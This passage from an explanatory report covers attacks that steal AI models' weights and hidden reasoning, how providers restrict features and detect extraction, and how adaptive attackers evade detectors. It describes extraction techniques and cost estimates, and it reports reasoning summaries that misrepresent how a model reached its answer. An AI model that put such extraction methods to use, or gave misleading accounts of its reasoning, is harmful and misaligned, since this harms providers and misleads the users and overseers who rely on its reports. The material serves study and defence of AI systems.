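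However, the problems were easy for these teachers. Half of Claude's reasoning traces were no longer than 175 tokens, and a summary can include most of the content of a trace that short. Traces for difficult tasks can be far longer, so their summaries have to leave out much more. The result also depends heavily on the student. Qwen2.5 students finished with the same scores whether they had trained on exact traces, expanded summaries or nothing before RL, and two other small models were too weak for a useful test.

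### OpenAI's test of cyber capabilities

OpenAI tested whether a teacher model's harmless work on programming and defensive security could give a student model skills that are also useful for cyberattacks. To measure the value of exact reasoning traces, it trained two versions of the same pretrained student. One learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer can normally see, and the other had the teacher's exact reasoning.

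After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with what O'Shei describes as lightweight RL. According to OKdiario, the student with exact traces then did better only at the largest amount of computing the students were allowed while working on a problem, and the student with summaries did better at lower amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the advantage at higher budgets but not the reversal at lower ones. Neither outlet gives the size of the differences.

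OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also reported a result that favours summaries at most budgets, which it is unlikely to have wanted to advertise.

### Why the two conclusions differ

OpenAI's results are compatible with those in "Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning", although the conclusions sound opposed. In both studies, exact traces gave the student an advantage after fine-tuning, and RL removed much of it. The studies differ on what remained, but they measured it differently. Javaheri and colleagues scored a single answer of at most 2,048 tokens. If exact traces help mainly when a student can use a lot of compute, as OpenAI found, this test would probably not have detected the benefit.

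Long traces may also teach a student model something that short ones can't. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Xint, a security firm, considers raw reasoning richer training data because it shows abandoned approaches and corrections. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the opposite. With R1 as both surrogate and teacher, Qwen scored 74.1% on MATH500 after training on inverted traces and 72.2% after training on the real ones, perhaps because the inverted traces left out the dead ends. Xint's view and this result could both be right if dead ends distract a student model on problems it can solve directly but help it recover from mistakes on longer ones. Nobody in these studies tested this explanation.

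The people behind the July campaign against OpenAI could already read the answers and summaries, so they evidently expected the hidden traces to be worth the extra effort. Other competitors see less value in copying. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training large models at ByteDance, calls distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), he argues that the resulting jump in ability makes it hard for a company to judge its own pretraining. He also expects traces to become less readable, and therefore less useful to copy, as models do more of their thinking without words.

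### Results that would change a provider's decision

A provider that hides traces needs to know how long the student with summaries takes to catch up. In the experiment with the open teacher, that student averaged 31.0% over all three tests after its second round, slightly more than the 30.5% the student with exact traces reached after its first. The attacker therefore needed roughly one more round of training to make up for the hidden traces. If that also holds for large models and long tasks, hiding traces only delays a competitor. If the student with exact traces instead stays ahead however long both train, hiding traces protects something that a competitor can't replace with more computing.

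The answer also depends on what the provider fears. A competitor that wants to sell a cheap model cares about performance at a low budget, where OpenAI's student with summaries did better. Someone preparing a cyberattack can let a model work on one target for a long time, so even an advantage that appears only at the largest budget would be a reason to hide the traces. A provider can also refuse to answer questions on such dangerous subjects. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5 foiled one attempt to distil its cybersecurity skills by refusing the requests.

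Hiding more of a closed model's visible output protects very little if a student model can learn as much from an open model's traces, as was mostly the case with R1 as the open model and GPT-5.4 mini as the closed one. The provider would have more to protect if its model were clearly better than the open ones.

A provider could also withdraw the summaries. In the trace inversion tests with R1 as the surrogate, this lowered the students' scores on MATH500 and JEEBench by 2 to 5 points. Without the summaries, Qwen still scored 41.6% on JEEBench, 13 points above its starting score. Withdrawing them would therefore take an explanation away from every customer and still leave the attacker with most of the gain.

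## How to measure what a restriction gains and costs

A provider that restricts a combination of features should know how much harder the change makes an attack, and how much it takes away from honest customers. Researchers have no standard way to measure this. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), the study of model stealing lacks both an agreed description of the attacker and best practices for evaluation. A sensible order of work would be:

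1. Name the secret precisely enough to test whether an attacker has it.
2. List every feature that carries information about it.
3. Find the cheapest known attack before the change and the cheapest one after it.
4. Tell attackers how the restriction works, let them redesign their attacks, and compare the costs again.
5. Find out which honest uses stop working and what the substitutes cost.

### The secret and the features that reveal it

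Which attack looks most dangerous can depend on what the provider wants to protect. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained a small Llama model on a larger one's answers, using six methods with 1,000 queries each. Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answer from each reply, produced a model that averaged 61.05% on six tests, almost the highest score, but whose replies resembled the original's least (0.073 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). QEDKS, which invents follow-up questions, produced the closest resemblance (0.349) but a lower average score (59.10%). A provider should therefore worry more about Model Leeching if it fears a rival product, and more about QEDKS if it fears a close imitation.

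The list of features has to include some that nobody designed as outputs. For hidden reasoning, it should include the length of the encrypted block, the token count on the bill and the delay before the answer, as well as the block itself and the choice of model, because all of these carry information. Matthew Green's experiment in Cryptography Engineering, described earlier, used such signals to read one byte of a secret in 80 requests, ten per bit. Tying blocks to their conversation does not prevent this kind of leak.

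The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features make 45 pairs, and an attacker can also use three or more together or combine results from different requests.

### Units of cost

An attacker cares about the number of requests, which determines how long the attack takes if the provider limits requests per minute, and the number of tokens sent and received, which determines the bill. An evaluation also needs to measure the attack's precision, meaning how closely the recovered values match the true ones, and its success rate, the share of attempts that reveal the secret.

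The before-and-after cost ratio is

R = C(after) / C(before)

where each C is the cost of the cheapest known attack that gets the same secret with the same precision. The table applies this to OpenAI's decoupling of logit bias and logprobs, using the costs that Carlini and colleagues reported.

| Cost per logit | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, with one-word answers before the change | 0.25 | 3.7 | 15 |
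| Requests, with 20-token answers before the change | 0.0125 | 3.7 | about 300 |
| Tokens on gpt-3.5-turbo, with 20-token answers before the change | 0.35 | 33 | about 95 |

The ratios differ so much because attackers can no longer read many logits from one long answer. The token ratio matters more to an attacker short of money, and the request ratio matters more to one short of time.

These ratios don't account for the drop in precision from 23 bits to 18. If the number of requests grows in proportion to the number of bits, recovering all 23 would take about 4.7 requests per logit, and the ratio of 15 would become 19. This correction doesn't matter for an attacker who needs only 18 bits.

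When an attack sometimes fails, the useful figure is the cost per success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt to recover a reasoning trace costs 7 cents and works half the time, each recovered trace costs 14 cents on average. At a success rate of 0.2%, the lowest in OpenAI's 2026 tests, it would cost $35. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model always refuses to repeat a particular trace, more attempts won't recover it.

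Safeguards can also make an attack that still succeeds take more requests and input tokens. Panfilov and colleagues sometimes had to request GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning in pieces of fewer than 50 tokens. At that size, extracting a 3,000-token trace takes more than 60 requests instead of one. The attacker also has to send the whole reasoning block with each request, so the total input grows from about 3,000 tokens to more than 180,000.

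A single ratio may not be enough for imitation. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, student models trained with Model Leeching and QEDKS became less accurate. A provider therefore has to test several query budgets, because halving the number of answers an attacker can collect won't necessarily make the student worse.

### What a fifteenfold increase stops

The estimated cost of recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is $2,000. If a restriction multiplied that by 15, the attack would cost $30,000. A customer with $2,000 could no longer afford it, but one with $100,000 still could.

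Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result for the richer customer. The estimate for attacking another version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, was $8,000, and 15 times that is $120,000. If the bill instead rises 95-fold, as the number of tokens does, even the $2,000 attack costs $190,000.

Falling prices work in the attacker's favour. If the price of a request halves every year, the $30,000 attack costs $15,000 after one year, $7,500 after two and $1,875 after four, when the first customer can afford it again. If prices fall by a factor d each year, the protection lasts

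t = log R / log d

years. For R = 15, this is 3.9 years if prices halve annually and 1.2 years if they fall tenfold. A cheaper attack shortens the period further. The step from simple binary search to the best search without logprobs, for example, saved attackers as much as almost a year and a half of halving prices would.

But the secret also loses value over time. Few competitors will pay for the last layer of a model that newer models have surpassed, and an attacker can't query a model that the provider has withdrawn. The relevant price is that of the model under attack, because querying a newer, cheaper model with the same abilities doesn't reveal the old one's weights.

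### Why the old attack is a poor test

If a provider tested decoupling only with the attack that prompted it, the results would overstate the protection. That attack would always fail because the bias no longer changes the list of logprobs, but an attacker could still find a hidden logit in about 14 requests by using binary search on the text.

The block-list that Carlini and colleagues proposed would also pass this test, although it can still leak one logit per request.

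*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against inputs designed to fool a model, calls evaluation with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". These attacks were developed against earlier defences, so one may fail against a new defence only because nobody has adapted it. The guide advises defenders to ask why an attack fails and then try to make the attack work.

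*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again. The paper also recommends counting the best attack for each input instead of the best attack on average. Suppose one method recovers the first 50 of 100 reasoning traces and another recovers the last 50. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both recovers all 100.

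Researchers on model stealing were slow to test defenses against adaptive attackers. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) still listed such attackers as a subject for future work.

### Detectors that look for patterns in queries

Instead of restricting features, a provider can look for customers whose requests resemble an attack. Several such detectors worked very well against the attacks of their time but missed later ones.

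*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for services that classify inputs such as images. The detector measures the distances between a customer's queries and raises an alarm when they don't follow a bell curve, which is the assumed pattern for ordinary queries. An attacker who makes new images by slightly altering old ones produces distances that deviate from this pattern. PRADA detected all the earlier extraction attacks with no false alarms.

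*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) pointed out that detectors such as PRADA fail when customers collude, or when an attacker uses an existing collection of images that aren't closely related. In *ES Attack* (2020), researchers generated images from random noise and sent them to a classifier of handwritten digits. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images they checked. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that another kind of defence, adding noise to a classifier's confidence scores, gives almost no protection if the attacker keeps only the top label.

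Attackers have also beaten detectors meant to stop a related attack, in which a customer alters an image little by little until the classifier mislabels it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted existing attacks to evade four detectors that search a customer's history for similar queries. The best attack's success rate rose from close to 0% to almost 100% against all four. These attackers wanted to fool the model rather than copy it, but they had to evade the same kind of detector.

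Detectors designed for images don't transfer well to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tried PRADA in its original form on queries to language models. It raised alarms for 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, so it couldn't tell them apart.

Their own detector looks at 1,500 queries at a time. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the new queries with ordinary ones from the past:

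score = S(new, new) + S(past, past) − 2 · S(new, past)

S is the average similarity between pairs of queries from the two groups in brackets. If the groups contain the same mixture of subjects, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. The software raises an alarm if the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparisons between ordinary groups.

| Share of the 1,500 queries that came from an attacker | Alarms |
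|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can be a burden. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 groups of queries, and in ten of those groups an attack accounts for 10% of the queries. The detector finds nine of the ten but also raises about 300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 34 is real. The provider would need further evidence before closing an account.

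Liu, Guo and Dong also tested attackers who choose queries that look like ordinary traffic. In one experiment with a 5% share, this lowered detection from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. They tried this with only one extraction method on one task, and they expect that stronger attackers could do better.

Some of the same researchers tested the detector again in October 2026, in the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues. It caught the questions that QEDKS generates but mostly missed SeqKD, a simpler method whose questions come from existing collections and so look like normal use. Antidistillation sampling, the defence that poisons a teacher's answers, also worked against QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD, so a provider that tested only against QEDKS would have approved both defences.

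### How permitted requests add up

Designers of statistical databases had a similar problem in the 1970s. Such a database gives totals for groups of people but should not reveal anything about an individual, so it refuses queries about very small groups. Suppose a company's legal department has twelve employees, one of them a woman. The database would refuse a query for the women's total salary, but it would give the totals for all twelve employees and for the eleven men, and the difference is the woman's salary. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in 1979 that someone who finds one suitable group, called a general tracker, can work out the answer to any forbidden query by adding and subtracting the answers to permitted ones. An attacker uses the same principle when they read a logprob in one request, find a bias in others and subtract the two.

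Per-customer request limits have the same weakness, because the model's logits don't depend on who is asking. Suppose a provider allows each account 10,000 requests a minute. With one-word answers, recovering a last layer took about 102 million requests before decoupling and takes 1.5 billion now, so a single account would need 105 days instead of seven. An attacker could split the work across fifteen accounts and finish in seven days again.

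The extra accounts save time but not money, since the attacker still pays for 1.5 billion requests. They also cost very little. If an attack needs N requests, each account allows L requests in the time available, and opening an account costs a, the accounts add

a · N / L

to the bill. Fifteen accounts at $10 each would add $150. A limit low enough to require thousands of accounts would also block many honest developers, and the people who tried to extract OpenAI's reasoning in July 2026 averaged only about four requests per user at the campaign's peak.

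A provider that counts requests across all customers, rather than for each customer separately, may reveal what some of them send. If the limit for a prompt is 1,000 requests and a customer reaches it after 400, that customer knows that others have sent the same prompt. Counting across customers also makes attacks harder to detect, because an attacker's queries may make up all of one customer's traffic but only 5% of a group of queries from many customers.

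### What honest customers lose

A provider can also calculate the cost ratio for legitimate uses by comparing what each one cost before the restriction with what its cheapest substitute costs afterwards.

By this measure, the restriction on echo hurt some honest customers far more than attackers. Scoring a 1,000-token text used to take one request and 1,000 tokens. Without echo, it takes 999 requests and about 500,000 tokens. An attacker who switched from echo to forced answers needed the same number of tokens as before.

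Decoupling logit bias from logprobs preserved controlled generation, so developers can still ban words, force a fixed format or shift a model's style. Removing logit bias would have removed these controls. For simple formats, a developer could instead ask for the format in the prompt and repeat the request when the output doesn't follow it. If 90% of outputs follow the format, this takes an average of about 1.1 requests per usable answer. Prompting is a worse substitute for developers who need to adjust a word's probability slightly, because they can't do that reliably with instructions.

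The restriction did more harm to classification by token probability. A program that sorts texts into four categories needs the probabilities of all four labels, but an unlikely label may not be on the list the API returns. Before March 2024, a developer could add the same large bias to all four labels. This moved them to the top of the list without changing the differences between their logits, so the program could calculate how likely each label was compared with the others. Since the restriction took effect, the program gets a label's probability only if the label is among the top 20 without any bias.

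One researcher studying how well models infer personal traits from people's essays found out about the change when the experiment code broke. The researcher went back to reading the ordinary list, which almost always contained the labels the study needed. The loss is more serious for anyone studying answers that a model rarely gives.

The participant who started *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* wanted to remove certain tokens from the list and choose at random among the rest. A customer can still do part of this with arithmetic. After "Once upon a", removing "time" leaves 15.6% of the probability, including 11.4 percentage points for "midnight". Dividing 11.4 by 15.6 gives "midnight" a new probability of 73.1%, exactly what the API would have reported with "time" forbidden. But the customer can't recover the tokens that would have filled the empty places on the list.

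Uncertainty estimates still work for ordinary text, but they can be wrong when a developer also uses logit bias, because the API now calculates logprobs without the bias that was used to generate the text. If the bias forces a token from outside the top 20, the API reports that token's logprob as −9999.0. In an answer of 100 tokens, one such value lowers the average logprob by about 100. A program that uses the average to measure confidence will then give the whole answer a very low score, and the developer gets no error message.

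Where logprobs aren't available at all, as on GPT-6 models with reasoning on, a developer can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. If the true probability is 84%, 100 requests give an estimate with a typical error of about 4 percentage points. The developer has to pay for all 100 answers, while logprobs used to provide a more precise number with a single answer.

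A provider could measure the total loss by counting how many accounts used both features before the change and how many of those found a substitute. The researcher whose code broke complained that decoupling mainly made research harder, and had not heard of anyone trying to steal weights this way. But outsiders would rarely hear of such an attempt, because each request looks normal and only the provider has the logs. The researcher later partly accepted the case for pointing out the weakness and put most of the blame on OpenAI for not announcing the change.

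### Checks on the provider

Customers can also use leaked logits to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Finlayson and colleagues compare new outputs with the set of logit lists that the model's last layer could previously produce.

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same logits for the same prompt | No update |
| Different logits, but still combinations of the old lists | A new hidden prompt, or further training of the earlier layers only |
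| A small, structured change in the possible combinations | A LoRA update, an inexpensive kind of training that makes a limited adjustment to the weights |
| A completely different set of combinations | Further training of the whole model |

They have not yet found an efficient way to recognise a LoRA update. The method could also reveal a company that secretly sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence, but the company could avoid a match by training the model a little more.

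These checks use the same measurements as the attack, so decoupling increases the number of requests they need too. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, testing whether one new output fits the old combinations took about 1,000 requests before the change and takes about 15,000 now. Tracking ordinary logprobs takes far fewer requests and still shows that a model has changed, but it doesn't distinguish a new hidden prompt from new weights.

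### The dispute over secrecy

Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep such leaks. They argue that customers trust a provider more when they can check its model, and that the method allows an audit without revealing the weights. They see little harm, since full output distributions only make known attacks cheaper. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the harm and that providers don't need to change their APIs.

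Google withheld the size and design of PaLM 2, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The usual reasons for such secrecy are competition and safety, and neither depends on how much harm a single leak does. A provider may reasonably want to stop a small leak before someone finds a way to build on it. The same concern led Carlini and colleagues to publish an attack that had no immediate practical consequences.

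Hiding reasoning also lets a provider keep harmful content from users without training the model not to think about it. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to write only advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Training a model not to think about such things might teach it to disguise its reasoning, which would make it harder for the developer to notice when the model plans something harmful.

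That secrecy hurts customers when the reasoning contains their own data. They can't see whether a block includes a password, remove it before they share a conversation, or find out how the model used it. In their summary for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues write that users "lose sight of their own data". Tying blocks to an account and conversation stops strangers from reading them, but it doesn't let customers see their own data. It also stopped customers from decoding their own blocks with a weaker model, which had been an unofficial way to check them.

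Providers' summaries are not a reliable substitute for the model's reasoning. In one example, Opus 4.8 received a mathematics competition problem, and the summary described it working through the geometry step by step. The recovered reasoning began with the model recognising the problem and stating the correct answer, before any calculation. A customer who read only the summary would have believed that the model had worked out the answer.

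Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers should at least tell customers when personal information enters the hidden reasoning and explain how they protect it. They also propose that providers consider showing the full reasoning of older models, so that many more people could look for problems in it. This would harm a provider less than showing its newest model's reasoning, although a competitor could still train on the older traces.

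The case for leaving a leak open is much stronger for a model's hidden dimension than for its reasoning. The hidden dimension is one number of little use to a competitor, and customers can use the method that reveals it to check for changes to the model. A reasoning trace is valuable in itself, and customers who want to protect their own data don't need to see all of it. Telling them that a block contains a password would address much of their complaint and give a competitor almost nothing.

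### Three restrictions compared

The table compares the three restrictions on the same questions. For echo, the old attack used 20 prompt tokens and one generated token, and the new one uses one prompt token and 20 generated tokens. If a generated token costs r times as much as a prompt token, the ratio of the new attack's cost to the old one's is (1 + 20r) / (20 + r).

| Question | Echo and logprobs (2023) | Logit bias and logprobs (2024) | Reasoning blocks in other conversations and models (2026) |
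|---|---|---|---|
| What was the secret? | Logits at each position of a prompt, if security was the purpose | The last layer and the hidden dimension | The text of the hidden reasoning |
| What did the cheapest known attack cost before? | 21 tokens for 80 logits, excluding overhead | 0.35 tokens per logit on gpt-3.5-turbo | About 7 cents per trace through Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| What does it cost after? | 21 tokens for 80 logits, until the 2024 change | 33 tokens per logit | No published figure |
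| What is the cost ratio? | 1 if all tokens cost the same, 1.9 if generated tokens cost twice as much | About 95 in tokens, 15 to 300 in requests | Unknown, because providers changed several safeguards at once |
| Did attackers redesign the attack? | Yes, with forced answers | Yes, with searches that use only the text | Yes, in OpenAI's internal tests, and outside researchers later found other routes |
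| What did honest customers lose? | Scoring a text of their own in one request | Probabilities of chosen labels outside the top 20, and logprobs that match biased text | Depending on the version, changing models, editing conversations or resuming shared work with the reasoning intact |
| What became harder to check? | How likely the model finds a given text | Whether the provider has changed the model, and how | What the reasoning contains about the customer |
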